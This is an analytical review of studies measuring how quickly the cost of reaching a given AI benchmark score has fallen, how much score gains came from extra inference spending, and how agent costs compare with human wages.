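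Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are so far below most of Epoch AI's. They measured the cost of whole benchmark runs, which includes the extra tokens that reasoning models generate. Their data begin in April 2024 and so exclude the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. They also had almost ten times as many models per benchmark as Epoch AI.

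The first and third reasons are convincing. Two or three cheap releases seem to have set the slope behind the 900-fold figure, which is less likely to happen when the sample includes many models. The second reason fits the evidence less well, because Epoch AI found its fastest falls in the year before March 2025, and Gundlach and colleagues studied nearly all of that year.

Averaging probably explains some of the gap too, because the regression fits a single rate to all scores on a benchmark. When Gundlach and colleagues split GPQA-Diamond into score bands and followed the cheapest models in each, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

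### How much of the fall is algorithmic progress?

The price of a score can fall because developers find better methods, because chips get cheaper, or because companies accept smaller profit margins. The cause affects how long the price can keep falling, since margins can only shrink until the price reaches the cost of the computation.

To separate the three, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Anyone can host these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them, and a fall in price should mostly reflect better methods and cheaper chips. The open-weight price frontier fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on GPQA-Diamond and 4.7 on the mock AIME. They then removed the contribution of hardware. If the same computation costs 30% less each year, cheaper chips account for a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. Dividing by 1.43 leaves 3.2 and 3.3, hence their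 estimate of about threefold algorithmic progress a year.

The hardware figure comes from an Epoch AI analysis whose title gives a 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar. That improvement is equivalent to a 23% yearly fall in cost, rather than 30%. Using 23% would raise the two results to about 3.5 and 3.6. This change is small compared with the statistical uncertainty, as the 90% intervals run from 1.5 to 6.8 and from 1.4 to 7.9.

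The same approach gives a rough estimate of how much competition contributed to the fall in prices. The price fell 2.5 times as fast for all models as for open-weight ones on the mock AIME, but only 1.15 times as fast on GPQA-Diamond. Shrinking profit margins may explain much of the fall on the mock AIME and little of it on GPQA-Diamond, or the two ratios may differ by chance.

The "algorithmic" label is also broad, covering better training data and smaller models as well as cleverer ways of running them. The threefold rate describes the best open-weight models, not typical ones. Across all open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, with an interval that includes a rise. Adjusting for hardware removes even this small decline.

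An earlier paper by the same group, *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues), shows how much the estimated rate depends on the method. It compared open-weight models at mid-2025 prices, so that every model ran on current hardware. Prices fell about 12-fold a year for the cheapest model in each score band of a general-knowledge test, but three- or fourfold in a regression on all the models with middling scores. Input prices fell almost twice as fast as output prices, which favours agents, with their long inputs, over models that mostly generate text.

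### Price per correct answer

Erol and colleagues applied their cost-of-pass measure to ten models released between May 2024 and February 2025. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the cost halved every 2.6 months, which means it fell by a factor of about 25 per year. On the 2024 AIME, it halved every 7.1 months, a factor of 3.2 per year.

AIME was the faster-falling test for Gundlach and colleagues, so the contrast needs an explanation. With a human expert as the fallback, the cost of a problem that no model can solve stays at the expert's fee, however cheap tokens become, and AIME had more such problems than MATH-500. The curve that Erol and colleagues fitted was

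cost = a × e^(−bt) + c

where t is time in months and c is a floor that the cost approaches but never crosses. The halving times apply only to the part above the floor, so the total cost falls more slowly than they suggest. On the easier arithmetic tests and the knowledge tests, the cost dropped sharply with the first few releases and then levelled off.

### WeirdML

The longest record of costs for machine-learning work comes from *WeirdML*, a benchmark by the researcher Håvard Tveit Ihle. A model receives an unusual dataset and must write a program that trains a small neural network on it. In one task, the data are 512 points on a plane, some of which trace a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star, and the rest are noise. The network has to identify the shape. In another, it has to work out the original order of nine shuffled pieces of an image. Other tasks include predicting the winner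 of a chess game between beginners from the list of moves, and recognising digits with only 26 labelled examples and almost 16,000 unlabelled ones.

In each run, the model makes five submissions, writing a program and then revising it up to four times. The benchmark's software executes each submission on one older graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory and stops it after two minutes. The model receives the program's output and its accuracy on the test data before each revision. The run's score is the best of the five accuracies, and its cost includes all five calls to the model. Ihle averages the scores over at least five runs per task for most models, then over tasks.

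Ihle tested models going back to mid-2023 and drew the efficient frontier at six-month intervals from July 2023 to July 2025. At each date, he recorded the cost of the cheapest model that reached each score from 5% to 55%, in steps of 5 percentage points. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost about 60 cents a run. By mid-2025, the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B matched its score for about 0.14 cents, less than 1/400 of the cost.

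Across all the thresholds, the cost halved about every two months, a 64-fold fall per year. The exact rate depends on how the fitted line treats the scatter in the data. Attributing all of it to cost gives a halving time of 2.4 months, and attributing all of it to dates gives 1.7 months, so the annual factor could be anywhere from about 33 to about 150. Ihle repeated the analysis on Aider Polyglot, a benchmark of 225 coding exercises in six programming languages, and found halving times of 1.0 to 2.4 months. These results confirm that the cost fell fast, but the rate is uncertain because the record covers only about a year and the halving times imply annual factors from the tens to the thousands.

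Several features of WeirdML probably make its measured rate of cost decline faster. Ihle ran most models in the summer of 2025 and used the prices he paid then as their prices at release. That makes little difference for proprietary models, which usually keep their prices, but hosts may have charged more for open-weight models when they were new. The low score thresholds are also easy to reach, because a model can earn part of the score by submitting any program that runs. On the chess task, for example, always guessing that White wins gives about 50%.

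WeirdML has an advantage over older tests because developers could not have trained their models on thirteen of its tasks. Ihle kept those hidden and published full descriptions of only six others. The frontier snapshots end before the models of 2026, so they don't show whether the two-month halving continued.

### The estimates of 2026

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), published in February, put the fall at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In it, Epoch AI acknowledged that its 2025 estimate was weak evidence, because it did not account for reasoning models and was unusually exposed to training towards benchmarks. Epoch AI followed the essay in September with Roodman's study, the more rigorous analysis it had promised.

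*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, which summarizes that study (Roodman and Bye, 2026), reports that the cost of a given score falls by a factor of 16 to 19 a year for mathematics and 7 to 10 for games. The study also found that the decline slows as a score gets older. The cost falls by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches the score, a factor of 75 a year, and by 32% a quarter two years later, a factor of 4.7 a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can charge a premium for a new capability until rivals catch up.

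This slowdown can reconcile many of the earlier results, because researchers will find a steeper fall in cost if they follow scores that were recently the best in the world than if they follow old ones. It would also explain why cost fell fastest for the highest score band in Gundlach and colleagues' data.

*What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 blog post from the software company CatalystNeuro, used Artificial Analysis' cost per task. It concluded that a given level of performance cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier, and that the decline was accelerating. Zhu (2026), who set out to build a price index that a statistical agency could use, estimates a much slower decline in *The Price of Intelligence*: the list price per token of a model of constant quality fell by 40% a year, a factor of 1.7, between January 2025 and July 2026.

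| Source | What was priced | Period | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2025) | Tokens, cheapest model reaching a score | To March 2025 | 9 to 900 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark runs, efficient frontier | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 12 |
| Erol and colleagues | Correct answers, with expert fallback | May 2024 to February 2025 | 3.2 (AIME), 25 (MATH-500) |
| *WeirdML* | Runs of five submissions | Mid-2023 to mid-2025 | About 64 |
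| Roodman and Bye | Benchmark scores, cheapest way to reach each | 2023 to 2026 | 13 |
| CatalystNeuro | Index tasks | Year to August 2026 | About 30 |
| Zhu | Tokens, all models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 |

Zhu's index falls so much more slowly partly because it covers the whole market. It combines scores from 64 benchmarks into one measure of capability and estimates how the price of a given capability changes from month to month. A buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model sees prices fall faster. But this can't be the whole explanation, because when Zhu followed only the lowest price among models above a fixed capability, that price still fell by a factor of just 1.6 or 2.3 a year, depending on the capability level.

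Two differences remain: Zhu's main index is per token, so it misses any saving from models that need fewer tokens for the same job, and it starts in 2025, after some of the steepest falls. Zhu's central estimate fell only during 2025, in steps, as models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano arrived. From January to July 2026 the index didn't fall, though its margin of error allows for a modest drop. Prices of existing models changed by only 7% a year.

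For 56 models with usage data from the marketplace OpenRouter in 2025, Zhu found that the cost of a given score fell by a factor of about 7 a year, or about 22 after giving more weight to the models customers used most. Those rates are in line with the others in the table, so Zhu's low headline figure is not evidence that active buyers failed to benefit from falling costs.

Zhu could not establish any quality-adjusted decline in the cost of completed tasks. This doesn't contradict Roodman's result, because Zhu's data can't test it. The token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months, and the series includes only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier.

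### Why the same score gets cheaper

A model does one pass through its network for each token it generates, so a task gets cheaper if each pass costs less or the model generates fewer tokens.

The cost of a pass depends mostly on how many of the model's parameters take part in it. Developers can reduce that number by distillation, in which a smaller model is trained to imitate a large model's worked answers, or by using a mixture of experts, in which only some parts of the network are active for any given token. Gundlach and colleagues found that, in November 2025, mixture-of-experts models made up much of the open-weight frontier on GPQA-Diamond at medium and high cost, while conventional models were still the best value at the lowest cost. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance reaches models small enough to run on consumer hardware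 within a year.

Companies also get more work out of the same model and chips. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. Other techniques compress the model's working memory of the conversation, so one server can handle more requests. According to a November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

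Results on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems, show how shorter reasoning lowers cost. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens at high effort to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score at low effort with about 5 million. Epoch AI calculated that the cost fell by about a factor of three over those eight months, equivalent to a factor of 5.2 a year.

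The number of tokens fell by a factor of 8.6 but the cost fell by a factor of only 3, so GPT-5.2's tokens must have been nearly three times as expensive. An index of token prices would have shown a large increase, although the score became much cheaper to reach. Gundlach and colleagues argued that pricing by the token exaggerates the fall in cost when models reason at greater length. On FrontierMath, token prices would instead have hidden the fall, and this error may become more common if developers keep making reasoning more concise.

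The most dramatic example comes from ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. *Imagine if the price of oil dropped 300-fold in a single year* (Ghauri, 2025) compares two models on the ARC Prize Foundation's leaderboard. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75% at about $200 per task. A year later, GPT-5.1 did as well for $0.67 per task, a 300-fold fall. The comparison uses the cheaper version of o3, since the high-budget version cost about $3,000 per task.

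This example is a poor guide to the general trend. The $200 figure is for a preview model that customers couldn't yet buy, run with a very large number of tokens to set a record. Comparing the first model to reach a score with the cheapest one a year later captures the steepest part of the fall. An example from Roodman and Bye has the same problem, though less severely. A 75% score on GPQA-Diamond cost 30 cents per question with an o3 model released in January 2025, and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. This 725-fold fall is more than 80-fold a year, six times their average rate.

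### Does a cheap model with the same score do the same work?

All these rates assume that two models with the same score are equally capable. This assumption fails if the later, cheaper model matches the score only because test questions leaked into its training data or its developer trained it heavily on similar problems. The measured cost then falls faster than the cost of the capability the benchmark is meant to test.

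Zhu tested how much contamination could matter. Ten older benchmarks link his capability scale over time, and six of them showed patterns that contamination could produce, though the patterns don't prove it. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but it changed the gaps between their scores, and the estimated fall in cost depends on those gaps. The annual factor dropped from 1.7 to 1.4 in his main estimate, and from 2.4 to 1.5 in the version that takes the capability scores at face value. Nobody has run a comparable test on Roodman's 13-fold estimate, which rests on only five benchmarks.

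Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle. A small model may match a large one on exam questions and then fail when a task develops in an unfamiliar way. There may also be a minimum size below which a model can't be a good general agent, however well its makers train it. If so, the cost of agentic work will eventually fall more slowly than the cost of answering questions.

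There is little evidence on agents. Most of the estimates come from tests with short questions and answers that a computer can check. SWE-bench Verified is the main exception, but its 13 observations on the frontier are too few to show whether the cost fell. WeirdML is closer to real work, since the model has to write a program and respond to its failures, but it allows only five attempts at small problems. A reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's article argued that trustworthy open-ended work also requires retries, software to check the results and a person to approve them, and that the cost of those may fall far more slowly.

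Another reader, Nils Lehr, asked whether investors are paying for part of the decline. AI companies have sold their services at a loss, and a subsidised price can fall faster than the cost of providing the service. But the cost of a given score still fell more than fourfold a year on open-weight models, which independent hosts have less reason to sell at a loss because anyone can offer them. This suggests that subsidies are not the main cause.

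## How much of the rise in scores was bought with more spending per task?

On GPQA-Diamond, about half of the progress between April 2024 and November 2025 went with higher spending per benchmark run. On SWE-bench Verified and the mock AIME, the share was less than a fifth. Gundlach and colleagues compared two regressions, fitted to the models that were on the efficient frontier when they came out. One relates the score to time alone:

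log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × t + ε

The other also holds the cost of running the benchmark fixed:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a′ + b′ × t + c × log₁₀(cost) + ε

As before, p is the share of questions a model gets right, b is the yearly gain in log-odds, b′ is that gain at a fixed cost, and c is the gain that goes with a tenfold rise in cost. If b′ is much smaller than b, much of the visible progress came with higher costs.

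| Benchmark | Observations | b | b′ | Share of b that goes with cost | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 48% | 0.57 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 | 19% | 0.73 |
| Mock AIME | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 | 15% | 1.50 |

On GPQA-Diamond, a year of progress at the rate b would raise a score from 50% to 79%, but only to 66% at the rate b′, which holds cost fixed.

Cost accounts for a much smaller share of the progress on the mock AIME than on GPQA-Diamond (last column), even though a tenfold increase in cost went with a much larger gain on the mock AIME. This is because spending rose much less in the AIME sample. By the formula used earlier for the record holders, 10^((b − b′) / c), cost grew only about twofold a year there and in the third sample, compared with about 12-fold a year in the GPQA-Diamond sample.

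Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the best score available below various price caps. On GPQA-Diamond, progress under the caps levelled off. On the mock AIME, models that cost $0.10 to run matched the scores of $1.00 models after only about three months.

The estimate of one half depends on which models are included. Among the seven record holders on GPQA-Diamond, b and b′ are both 1.00, so controlling for cost makes no difference. Gundlach and colleagues also report that the record holders improved 48% faster than the efficient-frontier models did at constant cost (1.00 against 0.68), which implies that about a third of the record holders' progress was associated with higher cost. For SWE-bench Verified, the standard error on b is 0.57, so the 19% estimate is very uncertain.

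### Why the regressions don't show cause

Both regressions compare different models, not the same model at different budgets. More expensive models also tend to be larger and better trained, so the coefficient on cost includes some of the benefit of size and training. A higher score can also lead to a higher price, because developers can charge more for a model that does well. Both effects would make the regressions overstate how much spending raises scores.

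Holding cost fixed can also remove too much of the improvement. Suppose a new training method teaches a model to reason for longer, which raises both its score and its token use. The second regression then attributes part of the improvement to cost, although no amount of money would have produced it without the training. As an extreme example, Noam Brown, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said in the No Priors podcast episode *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026) that GPT-3 could have done little more with a budget of $10 million than with $1 or $10.

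Gundlach and colleagues attribute progress to higher prices in one heading, but they mostly write that it is "associated with" higher prices, which is the right, more cautious wording.

### One model at several budgets

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford came closer to measuring how much of the rise in scores more spending caused. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), he compared a reasoning model at several budgets with the model it was probably built from.

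Developers train a reasoning model in two stages. Pre-training teaches it to predict the next token of existing text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for solving problems correctly, and in the process it learns to reason at length. Ord used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the reasoning model and assumed that it was built on the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5.

He plotted Sonnet 3.7's score against the logarithm of its output tokens, drew a line through the points, and read off the score at the number of tokens the base model used. The difference between that score and the base model's is what training added at equal length. The rest of the gain, up to Sonnet 3.7's best score, required more tokens.

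| Benchmark | Points gained at equal length | Points gained from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the top score took about 30 times as many tokens as the base model used, and on GPQA-Diamond more than 10 times. Ord concedes that fitting a straight line exaggerates how much of the AIME gain came from extra tokens, because the base model's score is close to zero, where the true curve must flatten. When he used an S-curve instead, training still contributed much less than the extra tokens. If Sonnet 3.7 had other improvements over its predecessor, the true effect of reinforcement learning at equal output length would be even smaller. This evidence comes from only one pair of models from one company.

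Ord reworked data from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), which had found that training and longer reasoning contributed roughly equally to the gains. Epoch AI measured each gain as the extra pre-training computation that would have had the same effect, while Ord used a different unit. The two analyses also differ on what counts as training. Even with its extended thinking switched off, Sonnet 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Sonnet 3.5. Epoch AI counted the resulting gain as training, with a caveat, while Ord attributed part of it to the extra tokens.

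Any split of the improvement between training and longer reasoning depends on which is counted first. The base model had not learned to make good use of reasoning 30 times as long, so the 28 points on MATH required both the training and the extra tokens. Ord's percentages are best read as the share of the improvement that customers have to pay for again with every use, not as a measure of how much the training was worth.

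A model without this training can still use a bigger budget more crudely, by making many attempts and having a checker pick out a correct one. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two small open-weight models on 48,000 mathematics problems and then gave each model up to 1,024 attempts per test problem. The most common result, especially in mathematics, was that the trained model did better than its base on a single attempt but worse over 1,024, so training had mostly reduced the number of attempts needed. On BoxNet, a task where the base model rarely succeeded, training raised one model's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on a single attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. If the chance of success on each attempt is close enough to zero, no feasible number of attempts can replace training.

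### The exchange rate between training and inference

A developer pays for training once and for inference at every use. If more reinforcement learning could replace longer reasoning, the cost per task would not have to keep rising. Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that this substitution takes a lot of extra training relative to the reasoning it saves.

His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. One plots o1's accuracy on the AIME against the computation spent on reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against the computation spent on answering (inference). Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and cover about a hundredfold range. Over that range, more inference raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, and more reinforcement learning raised it from roughly 33% to 66%.

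The line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep as the line for inference, so multiplying inference by k raises scores about as much as multiplying reinforcement learning by k². For example, going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much inference or about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

The factor of 10,000 is a round number. A rise from 33% to 66%, taken literally, is 16.5 points per tenfold increase, so 60 points would take a factor of about 4,300. A later OpenAI chart shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning grew 10,000-fold from early o1 to o3. At that rate, 60 points would take a factor of about 7,400.

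Ord also checked the rule against finished models. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens for the same score, close to the √10-fold reduction the rule predicts. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on SWE-bench and GPQA-Diamond. But this fits the rule only if GPT-5 was trained with ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, a figure Ord inferred from the rule itself.

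The poor return on reinforcement learning hardly mattered while it used little computation. Suppose it uses 1% as much as pre-training. Increasing it tenfold then raises the total cost of training by 9%, from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training, and saves two thirds of the tokens at every later use. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 to 11 times the cost of pre-training. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had reached this point. In November 2025, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far from it, with perhaps another jump or two in reasoning ability to come. After that, he expected the main option left to be longer reasoning, which raises the cost per task.

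In a later comment in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord said he had predicted appreciable slowing in 2027 or later, rather than in 2026. He added that the problem might hardly show up in the results of a benchmark that ignores cost.

### Epoch AI's reply

Jean-Stanislas Denain responded to Ord for Epoch AI in February 2026 and agreed with much of his argument. He agreed that where a model can solve a task at all, more inference often seems to raise its score more efficiently than more reinforcement learning. He thought Ord might even have underrated inference, since the estimates mostly leave out methods such as running a model several times and keeping the best answer. He also accepted that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by letting models work for longer, which makes each use of the new ability expensive.

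He objected to the 10,000 figure because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, Ord was reading slopes off a handful of points, and such slopes often depend on details that outsiders can't see. The last two complaints still stand, but a later version of the o1 charts, reproduced in Ord's essay, partly resolves the first. In that version OpenAI labeled the relative amounts of computation, and they span the hundredfold range that Ord had assumed.

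Denain argues more convincingly that training methods have probably improved. He cites an experiment in which one reinforcement-learning method gained more than twice as many points per tenfold increase in computation as an older method, GRPO. If OpenAI's methods had improved by a factor of two since o1, the line for training would be as steep as the line for inference, and Ord's figure of 10,000 would fall to 100. The experiment used far less computation than o1 or o3, so nobody outside the companies knows whether the improvement carries over. But OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning when it was a tiny part of the cost of training, so the o1 chart is a poor guide to how efficient a company can make it.

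The slope in the middle of a curve also can't be used to determine its ceiling. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) models the success rate as an S-shaped function of the logarithm of computation, with separate parameters for how efficiently a training run improves and the level at which it plateaus. Cheng and colleagues found that S-curves and straight lines can both fit such data, and that how well they predict later training varies with the training problems and the subject of the test. This is not enough support for an extrapolation over a 10,000-fold range.

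Better methods may make the curve steeper without changing its shape. Microsoft AI (2026) says it optimised the reinforcement learning behind its MAI-Thinking-1 model for "sustained log-linear climbs" over thousands of steps, which are still straight lines on a logarithmic axis.

Denain also argued that the cost of reaching a given score falls fast, so the burden on buyers may not last. The estimates in the previous section support him, but falling costs don't help a buyer who needs the best model now.

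### What happens when every model gets the same large budget

McFadyen and colleagues at AISI ran the controlled experiment that the regressions can only approximate. They gave successive models from the same two companies identical instructions, tools and token limits, and recorded how scores rose as the models used more tokens.

The study covers up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. Its main part tests six models, all released between May 2025 and March 2026, on each of five benchmarks. These are Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. The rest of the study uses two cybersecurity benchmarks that AISI had already run on an overlapping set of models. The token limits were roughly 10 to 1,000 times the benchmarks' defaults.

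The scaffold let a model use so many tokens by replacing older parts of the conversation with a summary whenever the conversation grew too long. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the run ended if it kept submitting essentially the same one. Each model made ten attempts at every task, five with feedback on whether its answers were right and five without.

The table shows the average gain when the budget rises from the highest that published evaluations typically use to the study's limit. The last column gives that gain per tenfold increase in budget.

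| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Limit in the study | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
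| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving when they reached the budget limit. The fourth column shows almost no effect from a larger budget only because the benchmark's typical budget was already close to that limit. Most models were also still improving at the largest budgets on the cybersecurity benchmarks. On HealthBench, however, using more than 600 times as many tokens barely raised scores.

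The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam have margins of error of ±11.0 and ±10.4 points, almost as large as the gains themselves, and the FrontierMath sample has only 12 problems. The scoring was also generous, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, even when the model wasn't told which one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget raised scores by 15.5 points when models were told whether each answer was correct and by 8.3 points when they weren't. A customer with no answer key should expect a gain closer to 8.3 points, or less.

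How a model uses its tokens can matter as much as how many it gets. Splitting the 10-million-token budget on HealthBench among ten separate attempts and counting the best one raised the success rate from 50% to 78%. The same change added only about three points on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath than with a single long attempt.

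### New tasks, fewer failures, but not always fewer tokens

McFadyen and colleagues then asked what had improved from one generation to the next. They separated three things:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent attempts.
- Reliability is how often it succeeds on the tasks within its reach.
- Efficiency is how many output tokens it needs to solve them.

Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis. They were also more reliable on all but HealthBench and more efficient on four, with no clear change in efficiency on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. On several benchmarks, including FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the extra reach came mostly from harder tasks. The analysis left out one of the cybersecurity tests because it consists of a single task.

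Harder tasks take more tokens, so a model that solves more of them can look inefficient. McFadyen and colleagues therefore repeated the efficiency comparison on only the tasks that every model could solve, and found the same overall pattern. They counted tokens rather than dollars, so the study can't show whether the newer models were cheaper to use.

The older models failed tasks that their successors solved with the same budget. Within the range of the study, more spending would not have made Opus 4 perform as well as Opus 4.6. This is the best evidence against the view that developers have raised scores only by spending more per task. It also fits Ord's account better than it may seem to, because much of the newer models' advantage appears only at large budgets. Training makes models better at using tokens, but customers still have to pay for a lot of tokens to get much of the benefit.

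Although average scores have risen, AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### Scores against budget

If newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones do, the measured pace of progress depends on the budget used. AISI found that the time horizon of leading models on its cybersecurity tasks grew about 60% faster with a limit of 50 million tokens per task than with a limit of 2.5 million. A low limit also cuts off the longest tasks first, because agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a person longer.

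According to METR's survey of metrics, one score at one budget is good enough only if the agent's performance levels off at a fairly low cost. HealthBench meets this condition for a single long attempt, but TerminalBench doesn't.

Brown argued against reporting single scores, both in an essay and in his June 2026 conversation on No Priors. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, its benchmark table showed gains of only a few percentage points over GPT-5.4 on some tests, and people doubted that the new model was much better. But GPT-5.4 reasoned for much longer at its maximum setting. Brown said GPT-5.5 was a substantial improvement at equal reasoning time. He works for OpenAI, whose model looks better by this method, but the reasoning applies to any company's models.

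A developer can run a model five times, have a judge pick the best answer and publish a higher score, even though the model is the same and the cost is five times as high. A table with one score per model leaves out this spending, so it understates progress when a new model costs less to run than the old one and overstates progress when it costs more.

Brown proposes that developers either state a fixed budget in tokens, money or time, or plot performance against the computation used. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at a 2026 machine-learning conference, he extended the proposal to the frameworks companies use to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Those frameworks mostly assess what a model can do without specifying how much the user can spend, although a model may be harmless with a budget of $10 but dangerous with $10,000.

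The alternative is to let each model run until its score stops rising, which worked when models quickly ran out of useful things to do. Brown said that with good scaffolding, current models can keep improving for weeks on some benchmarks, longer than a tester can reasonably wait. He suggested measuring the curve up to an affordable budget and projecting the rest, but said there had been little research on how to do this. AISI is working on such projections and on a "minimum informative budget" for each test, the point beyond which more tokens no longer help a model solve new tasks.

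## Are AI agents getting more expensive relative to human labour?

AI agents were probably not getting more expensive relative to human labour on METR's software tasks, at least up to early 2026. A 2026 analysis of METR's data by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that a typical successful run near the limit of a model's ability cost about 3% of what a person would earn for the same task, and that this share had not risen as models improved. The analysis was a reply to Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), which had found moderate evidence that the best agents were getting more expensive relative to people, and that some already cost about as much as a software engineer.

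For a task at the edge of what a model can do, the quantity in dispute is

cost ratio = C / (w × T)

where C is what the model's work costs, T is the model's time horizon in hours and w is a person's hourly wage. If C and T both triple in a year, the ratio stays the same. It rises only if cost grows faster than the horizon. That is a high bar, because METR estimates in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024, or about 17-fold a year. But Ord had reason to suspect fast growth in costs too. Over the seven years that METR's trend covered, models had grown about 4,000-fold in size, and the number of tokens they generated per task had grown about 100,000-fold.

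### How Ord read METR's chart

Ord divided the cost of a task at a model's 50% horizon by the length of that horizon and called the result the model's "hourly" cost. The hours are the time a person would need to do the task. If a model with a two-hour horizon costs $10 to run on a two-hour task, its hourly cost is $5, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

He first asked METR for its total spending on each model, but METR explained that those totals would be misleading. METR wants to measure the best a model can do at any price, so it lets agents run until more tokens stop helping. It stops some models soon after that point but spends many times more than necessary on others.

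He instead used a chart METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5, which shows how the horizon grows with spending. METR ran each agent with a single large budget, then worked out what smaller budgets would have achieved. For a cap of $5, for example, it counted a run as a failure if it hadn't finished by the time it had cost $5, and then fitted the usual curve to find the 50% horizon. Repeating this for many caps gives a curve for each model, with the cap on the horizontal axis and the horizon on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales.

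Ord added three things to the chart.

- **Lines of constant hourly cost.** If h is the hourly cost, then T = C / h, so log T = log C − log h. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with a slope of 1, and cheaper rates lie further to the left.
- **A sweet spot for each model.** This is where the model's curve just touches the leftmost of those lines that it reaches, which makes it the model's lowest hourly cost. Below the sweet spot, doubling the cap more than doubles the horizon. Above it, doubling the cap less than doubles it.
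- **A saturation point.** Here the slope has fallen to a tenth, so 10% more money buys only about 1% more horizon. Ord acknowledged that the choice of a tenth was arbitrary, but the point roughly matches where the curves appear to flatten.

The sweet spot is, strictly, where the average return per dollar peaks. Ord described it as the point where diminishing marginal returns set in, but on an S-shaped curve the return on each extra dollar starts falling earlier. A buyer at the sweet spot therefore already gets less from the last dollar than from some earlier ones.

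On the chart, a human software engineer costs $120 an hour at best. The table compares that rate with the hourly costs Ord read off the chart for three models. The implied cost cap is the hourly cost multiplied by the task length.

| Model | Point on its curve | Hourly cost | Implied cap per task | Share of $120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 | | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 | Start of the final plateau | $13 | | 11% |
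| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 | About $10 | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 | $240 | 100% |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 | | 33% |
| o3 | Full horizon, 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 | 290% |

Claude Sonnet 3.5 also had a sweet spot at about $0.40. Across all the models, hourly costs at the sweet spot differed by a factor of 100, but horizons differed by a factor of only about 15.

GPT-5's two rows show how quickly returns diminish. Raising the spending cap from about $10 to $240, roughly a 25-fold increase, extends the horizon less than threefold. A buyer who wants GPT-5's full horizon pays human rates, and the agent still fails half the time.

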